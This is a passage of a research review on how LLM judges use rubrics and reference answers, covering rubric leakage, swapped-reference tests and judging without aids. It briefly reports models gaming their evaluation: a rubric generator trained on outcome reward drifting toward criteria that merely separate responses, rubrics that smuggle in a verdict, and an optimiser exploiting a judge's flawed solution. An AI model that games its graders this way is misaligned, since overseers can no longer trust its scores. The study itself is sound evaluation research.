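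Much of both losses came from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4 for one altered version and 25.6 for the other. With a majority vote over five judgments, the unaltered version scored 46.2 and the altered versions scored 39.4 and 43.8. The altered versions seem to have kept most of the ability but applied it less consistently.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rubric writer much more information. A teacher model with 235 billion parameters describes the preferred and rejected responses, quoting passages as evidence, then writes a short rubric that explains why one was preferred. The researchers keep the rubric if a judge using it picks the preferred response. A smaller generator learns to write these rubrics from the question and both responses, using examples from only 3,000 questions.

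The teacher is told which response won before it writes the rubric. The generator doesn't get this label for new pairs, but it sees both responses, so it can pick the better one itself and write criteria that favour that response. It may then in effect be doing the judging and passing its verdict on through the criteria.

CDRRM's scores fit this possibility. With generated rubrics, a judge with 8 billion parameters and no judge training averaged 85.8 over three benchmarks. Fine-tuning the judge raised this to only 87.0. Liu, Yang and colleagues take the untrained judge's strong result as evidence of good rubrics, and it may well be. But a rubric that indirectly reveals the winner would also make training the judge unnecessary. One test would be to write a rubric from one pair of responses and use it on a different pair for the same question, where a useful criterion should still work but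 one tailored to the first pair may not.

Liu and Wang designed ReVeR to avoid this problem. A teacher model sees only the question, reasons about what the user wants, and writes a rubric. It then judges the preferred and rejected responses in separate sessions. The researchers use the human preference label only afterwards, to keep the examples in which the preferred response scored higher. Of 41,388 examples, 73.2% passed. This filter could still favour rubrics that happen to suit a pair, but it can't have changed the set of rubrics very much, because the teacher made only one attempt per example and most passed.

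Two student models with 4 billion parameters learned from the surviving examples, one as generator and one as judge. The judge marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and gives each principle, a matter of degree, a score from 0 to 100. The total is:

score = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

A response that meets two hard rules and gets 80 and 60 on two principles scores 2 + 140/202, or 2.69. A response that meets only one hard rule and gets 100 on both principles scores 1.99. The principle scores therefore affect the ranking only among responses that meet the same number of hard rules.

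ReVeR's judge can also run short programs, which helps because a rubric isn't enough if the judge can't check its rules accurately. In one example, a user asked for a response with at least 15 uses of the letter p, and both Rubric-ARM and ReVeR wrote this down as a hard rule. ReVeR's judge counted with a program, found 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and chose the first in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge tried to count by reading and chose the second response every time.

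Training raised average accuracy over eleven sets of response pairs from 57.0 to 68.1. Liu and Wang then trained the generator further by reinforcement learning, with the judge frozen. A rubric received a reward of 1 if it made the preferred response score higher, and 0 for a tie or a reversal. Average accuracy rose to 69.1, but the rubrics became less like what experts would write.

The next table uses RubricBench, where experts wrote the criteria from the question alone. "Match" combines the share of expert criteria that a generated rubric covers and the share of its own criteria that correspond to an expert one.

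| Rubric generator | Match, chat | Match, instruction following | Verdict accuracy, chat | Verdict accuracy, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 23.6 | 34.9 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| ReVeR, before reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 38.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |

On instruction following, the share of hard rules in the generator's rubrics fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. Some rubrics lost explicit requirements such as "written entirely in Spanish" and gained general qualities such as accuracy. The reward explains much of this change. Two responses often meet the same hard rules, and the generator gets no reward for a tie, while a score out of 100 nearly always separates them. The reasoning before each rubric also became less than half as long.

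Hiding the responses from the generator prevents it from tailoring a rubric to them, but doesn't guarantee a faithful rubric. An outcome reward trains the generator to write criteria that separate the two responses, whether or not those criteria describe what the user asked for. This resembles the STEP-GRM experiments, where an outcome reward lowered criterion accuracy, except that here the generator never saw the responses.

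### What the rubric writer can give away

| System | What the rubric writer reads | Where the right verdict enters |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' judge | Question, image and known answer | Other models' marks reward the judge |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Nothing about the particular problem | Expert scores reward the judge |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Question and all responses | Hints in some fine-tuning data; reward for the judge |
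| RM-R1 | Question and both responses | Reward for the judge |
| Rubric-ARM | Question only | Source of the first rubrics; rewards for both models |
| CDRRM | Question and both responses | The teacher reads it; filter on the rubrics |
| ReVeR | Question only | Filter on the teacher's output; reward for the generator |

Rubric-ARM's generator is never given a response, but Liu and Wang point out that it first learned from rubrics whose author had compared preferred and rejected responses. It may therefore have learned to write the kinds of criteria that separated those pairs and to leave out requirements that both responses met. This might be why its rubrics match the experts' less well than ReVeR's do, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

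A generator that reads only the question can still reveal the answer if it can solve the problem, and an outcome reward encourages this. On the egg question, "The response should say 79" will help a weak judge more reliably than "Every calculation should be correct". If training favours the more specific criterion, the generator learns to solve the problem and the judge learns to compare responses with the generator's answer, much as it would with a supplied reference. None of these experiments tests this directly. ReVeR's accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions rose from 59.3% to 64.4% after the generator's reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this account, but a fall in the number of ties could also explain the rise.

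Sample responses can also introduce the answer. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested untrained judges on JudgeBench with several kinds of rubric. In each column of results, the same model wrote the rubrics and gave the verdicts.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
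| Written from the question and eight sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| The same, after repeated refinement | 73.3 | 64.8 |

Rubrics generated from the question alone made both judges much worse. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, because a rubric of yes/no items can easily give two responses the same total. Accuracy below 50% is hard to explain without ties when a judge chooses between two responses.

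The refinement procedure splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples meet into narrower ones. It drops criteria that overlap or that favour a weaker model's response over a stronger model's, and gives less weight to criteria that are correlated with each other. Shen and colleagues attribute the gains to the resulting detail and variety.

The samples may also have helped by containing correct answers. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair that Shen and colleagues used. When the sample responses came only from GPT-4o, the refined rubrics gave 62.3% accuracy. Samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone gave 72.4%, almost as good as the mixture of both. A stronger model probably solves more questions, and a rubric writer that reads its solutions can use them in the criteria. Gemini's different style could also explain the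 gap, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

A ban on stating the answer, like the one Yu and colleagues use, would help only partly. For example, a judge given the criterion "The response should find that the boxes hold 84 eggs in all" isn't told the final answer but can skip most of the multiplication.

### Removing or replacing the rubric

A judge that has learned to depend on rubrics should do badly without one, or with one from a different source. There is little evidence on this, and some of it comes from untrained models. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a pair of commercial models, which averaged 71.3 over ten tests with a rubric step and 64.9 without it. About 70% of that difference came from two tests. On ordinary chat questions, the judge did ten points better without a rubric. These results measure how a rubric affects one untrained judge, so they don't show what training with rubrics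 does.

DeepSeek-GRM offers the closest thing to a removal test. Without principles, its overall score falls from 69.9 to 67.5:

| Benchmark | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 67.1 |

If Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained the judge, this result compares two kinds of training. If they only left out the principles at test time, the judge was working in an unfamiliar format. The first reading is plausible because another of their judges, which had the same training recipe but used the older pairwise format, scored 67.8. Either way, the loss is smallest on PPE Correctness, where the judge mostly needs to know the right answer. One would expect this of criteria that describe what matters without supplying that answer.

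They also replaced DeepSeek-GRM's principles with the filtered ones from GPT-4o, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 77.0 on Chat Hard and from 59.8 to 58.5 on IFEval. The trained judge evidently didn't need its own principles to do nearly as well, though the filter had given GPT-4o's an advantage. With DeepSeek-GRM's principles, GPT-4o scored 78.1 and 58.3, about two points better than with none, so training had produced principles that another judge could use. But DeepSeek-GRM had read the responses before writing its principles, which could therefore have carried some of its opinion of those responses.

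Liu, Yang and colleagues instead deleted one to three criteria from each training example in an earlier dataset, where most examples had at least seven, and retrained the judge. Its accuracy stayed between 95.23% and 95.70%, compared with 95.65% when nothing was deleted. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. It's also possible that the judge relied mainly on the responses and made little use of the rubric. Deleting all the criteria would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

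ReVeR's two generators share one judge, so comparing them provides another replacement test. On the RubricBench questions, the generated rubrics' match with the experts' rubrics fell by 5 to 8 points after reinforcement learning, while the judge's accuracy changed by about a point or less. A judge can therefore be about as accurate with rubrics that match the experts' less closely, at least when the generator was trained against that judge.

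The main experiments on Rubric-ARM and ReVeR don't test the trained judge without a rubric or compare it with a judge trained on the same pairs without one. Yu and colleagues' judge can't be tested without a rubric because it outputs only a list of marks for the criteria. The harm that training with rubrics might do to judging without them remains unmeasured for all three systems.

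## Tests that alter the reference or set it against the judge's knowledge

A judge with a correct reference in its prompt can reach the right verdict by comparing or by reasoning, and its accuracy doesn't show which it did. If the reference and the candidate are both 79, a judge that matches the numbers and a judge that multiplies 7 by 12 will both accept. A researcher can separate them by keeping the question and the candidate the same and changing only the reference. Suppose the reference in the egg example becomes 77:

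| Reference | Candidate | Judge that only compares | Judge that ignores the reference | Judge that wants a match and a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 79 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 79 | 77 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 77 | 79 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 77 | 77 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

An ordinary accuracy test includes only the first two rows, where all three judges agree. The last two rows tell them apart.

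A verdict that stays the same is harder to interpret than one that changes, because the judge's verdicts may depend little on anything in the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with rubrics. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to judge answers in health conversations against one criterion at a time, then reversed the criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they reversed the answer instead and kept the criterion, the verdict flipped in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, so the verdicts didn't depend closely on either text. A test of this kind needs evidence that the judge can compare an answer with a criterion when nothing conflicts.

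### References that contradict what the judge knows

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections of short factual questions and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA, and gave each question a second, false reference. In a random swap, the false reference was an answer of the same type taken from another question (a person for a person, a number for a number). In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. They kept only the plausible swaps that all 13 of their judges considered wrong. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate to match the true reference and another to match the false one. Pairing each candidate with each reference gives the four rows of the egg table for every question.

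The judges were prompted models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, instructed to grade against the reference. Lee and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct if it follows from comparing the answer with the reference provided. With true references, accuracy was above 90% in most settings. With random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%.

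An accuracy of 49.8% looks like guessing, but the separate rows show something more systematic. These are the results for random swaps on SciQ:

| Judge | Accepts the false answer when it matches the reference | Rejects the true answer when it contradicts the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 |
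| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

Only GPT-5 reliably does what the prompt asks. GPT-4o behaves like the judge in the last column of the egg table, accepting an answer only if it is both true and matches the reference. Lee and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they say, as they sometimes do, that it ignores the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B comes closer to ignoring it, since it accepts most true answers whatever the reference is. The small thinking model follows a fourth pattern, not shown in the egg table, and accepts an answer that is either true or a match.

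Size doesn't explain which judges follow the reference. The two thinking models and GPT-5 accept matching answers far more often than the rest, which suggests that reasoning before the verdict helps a judge follow the reference. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had mixed effects. The gap between its accuracy with true references and with false ones grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ's random swaps but shrank from 27.1 to 15.7 on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the reference. In one, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the candidate.

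The prompt's wording also has a large effect. Telling GPT-4o explicitly to rely only on the reference reduced its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and using a grading prompt from an earlier paper raised it to 74.3.

### References for values the judge can't know

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Judges Follow the Reference*. Their judges check the actions of AI agents. For example, an agent booking a hire car has to call a function with a vehicle ID, which it may have found in an earlier search. The judge reads a shortened record of the session and decides whether the proposed value is right.

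Ma and colleagues gave the judge a reference written by a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, which read the full record without seeing the proposed value. The reference stated the expected value and where it came from. Ma and colleagues then took references that named the correct value, replaced it with a wrong value for the same field, and changed nothing else. They tested four judges, two of which were language models and two of which were dedicated scoring models that output only a probability.

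On two of the three test sets, the judges' verdicts followed the altered reference. Their acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. Even among correct values that a judge had accepted without a reference, acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points when the judge was given the altered one.

Another of their tests needed no written reference. They moved a correct value from the user's request into a list of eight search results, and placed it either near the top or so far down that the shortened record cut it off. One wrong value stayed visible in both versions. When the judges could see the correct value, they separated right from wrong with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.999. When it was cut off, they ranked the visible wrong value above the correct one more often than not. A judge that only lacked information should have been unsure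 between the two, but these judges favoured whichever value they could find in the prompt.

Ma and colleagues also compared the effect of giving the judge a reference with the effect of letting it think first. They tested one judge, Qwen3.8-27B, on one test set and gave it the full record each time. The figures are AUCs multiplied by 100.

| | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 85.45 | 96.01 |
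| Thinking on | 90.27 | 94.74 |

Thinking added 4.82 points when the judge had no reference and subtracted 1.26 when it had one, so the best result came from a judge that read the reference and didn't think. Ma and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the reference and not from more reasoning by the judge. The judge could skip that reasoning because the model that wrote the references had already done a lot of it. In a related test, in which the judge read the shortened record, switching off the writer's thinking lowered the AUC from 95.09 to 88.18.

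### Does a confident belief explain the difference?

The two studies are easy to reconcile if judges override a reference only when they have a confident answer of their own. A model has learned from its training data who Mowgli's enemy is, but it can't have learned that the right vehicle ID for this customer is 657356933, so it follows the reference.

Several of Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The gap between true and false references was small for questions whose answers change quickly, on which a model is probably less confident. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person such as Elizabeth II than when it named an obscure one, perhaps because a judge has enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out confidently.

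Ma and colleagues found the same pattern as GPT-4o's on their third test set, for which they had generated the wrong values by rule. Without a reference, the judges accepted at most 11% of these values, so the values were evidently easy to recognise as wrong. When an altered reference gave such a value, acceptance of it rose by no more than about 20 points, but three of the four judges' acceptance of the correct value fell by 26 to 73 points. On the other two sets, an altered reference had made these judges accept the wrong value more often as well as the correct value less often.

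Other results show that disagreeing with a reference isn't enough to make a judge ignore it. In the plausible swaps, every judge considered the false reference wrong, yet most followed it. On questions from Natural Questions, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the false answers that matched a plausible false reference, compared with 54.3% for random swaps, although it disagreed with the reference in both cases. The difference is that a random swap can be absurd. One reference gave the number of University of California schools as 126 (the true answer is 10), and another named someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. A judge may take such a reference for a mistake in the data. Belief still seems to matter when the reference isn't absurd, since GPT-4o lost 22 points even with plausible swaps on SciQ, where the facts are well established.

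Lee and colleagues also used each judge's own wrong answers as the new references. The gap nearly vanished, and they take this as evidence that judges grade properly when the reference agrees with what they believe. But on these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge. If contradiction were enough to make a judge override the reference, it should have graded worse with the original references than with its own answers, but it did about equally well with both. Because the judge had answered all these questions wrong, its beliefs about them may have been weak, which may be why it followed the original references. None of the studies measured confidence directly, for example by asking each question many times and counting how often the answer changed.

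*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, because its questions take some working out. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 corrected maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers by six models. To create the wrong references, people edited the correct solutions, keeping the style but introducing a false fact or a faulty step that changed the final answer.

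On questions that GPT-4o could answer, five prompted judges had the following agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give):

| Reference | All judgments | Judge could answer the question | Judge couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

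The original table labels its last two columns only "Correct" and "Incorrect". They appear to separate the questions the judge itself had answered correctly from those it had not, a split Krumdick and colleagues use elsewhere. When marking single answers, a judge that always followed the wrong references would reject almost everything, which gives a kappa of 0. The judges' kappas were closer to 0 than to the kappas they reached without a reference.

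Knowing the answer did not protect judges from a false reference. Agreement was 0.22 on questions the judge could answer and 0.24 on the rest. A false reference lowered agreement most on the questions judges could have answered themselves.

This counts against the simplest version of the belief explanation, but a model may be able to work out an answer that it doesn't already know. It can recall Shere Khan at once, but it has to do the accounting to notice a faulty step in a worked solution to a leasing problem, and a judge that has been given a solution has little reason to do that. This suggests that judges override a reference when they can see the conflict without any work. That is an inference from studies with different questions and prompts, and no single experiment has tested it. If it is right, a reference that saves the judge from solving the question also prevents it from noticing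 that the reference is wrong. In the egg example, the judge has to multiply to discover that "Reference answer: 77" is false.

Judges sometimes appear to override a reference when they have only compared it poorly with the answer. Krumdick and colleagues found a few cases in which a judge recognised that the reference was wrong and overruled it. But when judges accepted an answer despite a wrong reference, it was usually by mistake, such as claiming that the answer and the reference agreed. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows how easily judges can make comparison errors even when their beliefs don't conflict with the reference. The correct label for answers that contained only half of the reference's content was "partly supported". GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of these answers correctly when the prompt told it to list the answer's claims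 and check each against the reference, and 87% when the prompt told it to list the reference's claims and look for each in the answer.

Wrong references also occur outside experiments. Of the 40 benchmark questions that Krumdick and colleagues corrected, 15 had come with a GPT-4 reference that was wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. A slightly wrong reference is more harmful than an irrelevant one, which a judge can recognise and disregard. When the researchers used random references from unrelated questions, overall kappa was still 0.50.

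### A true reference that leaves things out

A reference can mislead without containing anything false. In Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries, where a correct reference summary failed to help, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say which sentences in a summary contained errors. Its false alarms explain the scores:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences it marked as errors |
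|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge tended to mark true sentences as unsupported when the reference summary omitted what they reported. However, the rise from 80% to 85% is small enough to be noise.

In the last row, the article was in the prompt and would have confirmed the true sentences, yet adding the reference more than doubled the false alarms. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared two short texts of the same kind because this was easier than searching the article for the relevant passage, but they didn't test this interpretation separately. Two repeat runs gave almost the same scores, though all the runs used one judge and one collection of summaries.

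The judge seems to have treated the reference as complete, which does no harm when a question has only one right answer. On a set of such questions, the same judge scored 0.919 with only the reference answer and 0.852 with the background text that contained the answer. Part of this difference is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to pass. But with the reference, the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers (88.2% against 85.0%), which repetition doesn't explain.

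### The same test on trained judges

Almost all of these judges were general models that followed a prompt, and Ma and colleagues didn't compare versions of the two dedicated scoring models trained with and without references. The tests therefore show how judges behave when given a reference, but can't show that training with references caused that behavior. The results for prompted models suggest that a judge can rely heavily on references without such training.

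Following a false reference doesn't prove that a judge has lost the ability to solve the problem either, since it may be able to solve it but not do so when an answer is available. Qwen3.8-27B was one of the judges whose verdicts moved with the altered references, yet it reached an AUC of 0.90 with no reference when it was allowed to think.

The closest thing to a swapped-reference test of a judge trained with references is JudgeLM's riddle about birds in a tree, where the verdict followed the changed reference. That is a single example, with no comparison to a judge trained without references. A proper test would train two judges from the same model, one with references and one without, and give both the same false references for questions that each can answer unaided. If training with references teaches a judge to compare instead of reason, the first judge should accept answers that match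 the false references more often. Both judges would also need to be tested on prompts without references, to distinguish a judge that has learned to defer to the reference from one that can no longer work out the answer.

Developers could also train judges on cases where the reference conflicts with what the judge knows. One approach, which Lee and colleagues suggest, is to fine-tune judges on examples where the right verdict requires following the reference instead of their own knowledge. This should make judges more obedient. But with an outcome reward, a judge that solved the problem and trusted its own answer would lose reward, rather than just gain little from the effort.

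*C2* (2026) takes the other approach, with rubrics. It trains a Qwen3-8B judge on 5,000 comparisons without a rubric and 4,648 pairs of examples, in which the same comparison appears once with a helpful rubric and once with a misleading one. The labels come from existing preferences, so the judge should lose reward when it follows a misleading rubric, and it has to assess whether each rubric is reliable. The resulting judge picked the preferred answer 78.5% of the time on average, as often as a judge trained without rubrics that received them at test from a model four times its size. That average doesn't show whether the training made the judge more independent of the rubric. Testing this would require replacing helpful rubrics with misleading ones at test and counting how many verdicts change, for this judge and for one trained only on helpful rubrics.

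## Judging with nothing supplied, or with aids the judge writes itself

Most of the evidence on judging without aids comes from general models. Their training data may include some grading, but their developers didn't build them to expect a reference in every prompt. The drop in their accuracy without a reference therefore gives an idea of how much the harder task lowers accuracy, but not of how judge training affects it.

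### Taking the answer away

For the benchmark that supplied some of FARE's test scores, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong response. Judges marked each response separately, so guessing would score 50%. Yan and colleagues then ran 12 general models with and without the reference answer. These are six of them:

| Judge | With reference | Without reference | Loss |
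|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10 | 62.10 | 19.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00 | 74.40 | 17.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80 | 78.90 | 16.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.80 | 80.15 | 13.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25 | 75.00 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95 | 55.35 | 5.60 |

Eleven of the 12 models lost between 5.6 and 19 points. The exception, a model with a billion parameters, scored about 44% either way.

A judge that loses little when references are removed may still judge poorly without them. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than half as much as Qwen3-4B because it had made poorer use of the references, and the two scored almost the same without them. A judge's ability also seems to matter more without references. Qwen3-235B led Qwen3-4B by 1.8 points with references and by 5.75 without them.

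Yan and colleagues also tested several judges that other teams had trained to check answers against references, including the one by Su and colleagues, which scored 94.0%. They ran these judges only with references, so we can't make the most relevant comparison, between each judge's scores with and without them. JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 remain the clearest cases of reference-trained judges that researchers tested both ways. Six reward models trained without references picked the right response from each pair 62% to 78% of the time, but these figures can't be compared with those in the table because choosing between two responses is a different task from marking one.

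The loss can be much larger when nobody could work out the answer from the question alone. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices described in many papers. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

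With so few right answers, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the truth 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 84.9% of the answers and accepted 23.0% of them. If its verdicts were unrelated to whether the answers were right, it would still accept a right answer in 0.230 × 0.204, or 4.7%, of cases and reject a wrong one in 0.770 × 0.796, or 61.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 66.0%, and kappa is (0.849 − 0.660)/(1 − 0.660), or about 0.56, compared with 0 for the judge that rejects everything.

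| Judge | Kappa with the key | Kappa without | Wrong answers accepted, no key | Right answers rejected, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without the answer key, the two open models were close to useless as judges. Both ranked the system that answered from memory as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. The system was Qwen3-14B itself with no outside material, so Qwen3-14B may have been repeating its own mistakes when it judged. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of the wrong answers.

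When Han and colleagues gave Claude, the strongest judge, the passages that the systems had retrieved, up to eight per question, its kappa rose only to 0.576. A judge can't confirm a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages. On comparisons between materials and trends over time, Claude's verdicts without the answer key were nearly random, with a kappa of at most 0.09, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 with it.

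One of the six systems could query the database, and its mistakes were especially convincing. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer. This fell to 26.0% when Claude could also read the queries and their results, because it could spot errors such as calculating a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%. Reasoning helped the judge somewhat once it had evidence to examine, but training a judge to solve problems would not give it the missing device records.

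School physics is closer to the egg question, since a capable judge can in principle work through the problem. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports how far five models' marks were from the correct ones, as a fraction of the marks available. Giving the models the official solution cut the average error from 0.120 to 0.065 for Claude but only from 0.112 to 0.101 for Grok. Human markers had an error of 0.051.

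### Separating the answer from the criteria

Exam boards often publish marking criteria with the official answer, so removing a judge's rubric may remove both. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated the two. The judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, marked open-ended answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams.

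With the full rubric, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Stronger and more expensive models gave much the same scores as weaker, cheaper ones.

Lin measures agreement with a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

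An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. The ICC was 0.466 on six questions for which the exam boards had published no criteria and, in most cases, no official answer. It was between 0.94 and 0.98 on the other questions. Despite the lower ICC, the judges didn't disagree more without a rubric. Their highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.080 of full marks on those six questions, compared with 0.092 and 0.085 in the two groups of questions with the most detailed rubrics.

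The ICC was low because all the answers got similar scores. Their standard deviation was 0.043 of full marks, compared with at least 0.22 elsewhere. If judges' scores for any one answer always had a standard deviation of 0.045, the ICC would be 0.96 for answers with a standard deviation of 0.22, but 0.48 for answers with one of 0.043. Five of the six questions were writing or translation tasks, so the comparison is also partly between different kinds of question.

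A better test used the same 12 questions and the same answers throughout:

| What the judges had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. The judges' reasoning effort also began to matter. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the panel's full-rubric scores by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. The stronger models weren't in this test, so reasoning effort is again the only evidence that capability matters.

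The loss depended on whether the judges could find the answer themselves. On a maths question and one of the civics questions, they still told the six writers' answers apart as clearly as before. On questions that could only be checked against the key, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been.

There were no human markers, so the ICC shows that the judges agreed with each other, not that they were right. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so judges given "official answer only" had no help with them. The judges gave all the essays similar scores whatever they were given. The finding that criteria add nothing therefore applies only to questions that have an answer key.

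### References the judge writes itself

When nobody supplies an answer, the judge can try to work one out, and the simplest way is to reason before giving its verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared this with supplied aids, using small Qwen3 models and pairs of responses from RewardBench. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model show the percentage of correct choices:

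| What the judge had | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 |
| Reference by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 |
| Rubric | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 |
| Its own reasoning | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 |

On reasoning questions, the judge scored about ten points higher when it reasoned first than when it read a stronger model's answer and didn't reason. The reference answer may sometimes have been wrong, and Jayarao and colleagues don't report results for a judge that reasoned and also had it. On safety questions, the rubric worked best, probably because it defined a proper refusal, which a judge can't deduce from the question. A judge also needs some minimum ability to judge well by reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even when it reasoned first.

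Lin and colleagues had judges use their own answers as references. This tied judging more closely to solving but didn't always improve judging. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions themselves. The researchers expect this threshold to differ on other datasets.

The threshold probably depends partly on how they measured judging. They used F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 favours lenient judges. If half the candidates are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.67. With the same candidates and ten options per question, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own, as in the re-solving model of Chen and colleagues, scores 0.64 if it can answer half the questions and 0.73 if it can answer 60% of them. A threshold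 near 50% is therefore about what one would expect if the ordinary judge is very lenient. Under balanced accuracy, which gives the judge that accepts everything only 0.5, the self-written reference would start to help when the judge could answer far fewer of the questions.

A self-written reference helps most when the judge can solve the question but would otherwise accept a wrong answer. It hurts when the judge gets the question wrong. On the egg question, a judge that had written "Reference answer: 77" would reject the right answer, but without that line it might have noticed that the candidate's multiplication was correct.

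*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) shows what can happen when such a mistake goes uncorrected. The judge solved each programming task once, and an optimiser then revised candidate programs to raise the scores they got by comparison with the judge's solution. On one task, the judge's program passed all three hidden checks, and the candidates could no longer earn high scores without being correct. On another task, reading durations from text, the judge's program accepted malformed input and passed only two of the three checks. In one run on that task, the candidates settled at the same pass rate as the judge's program while their scores looked excellent. In another run they ended with a higher pass rate, so the judge's mistake didn't always limit how correct the candidates became.

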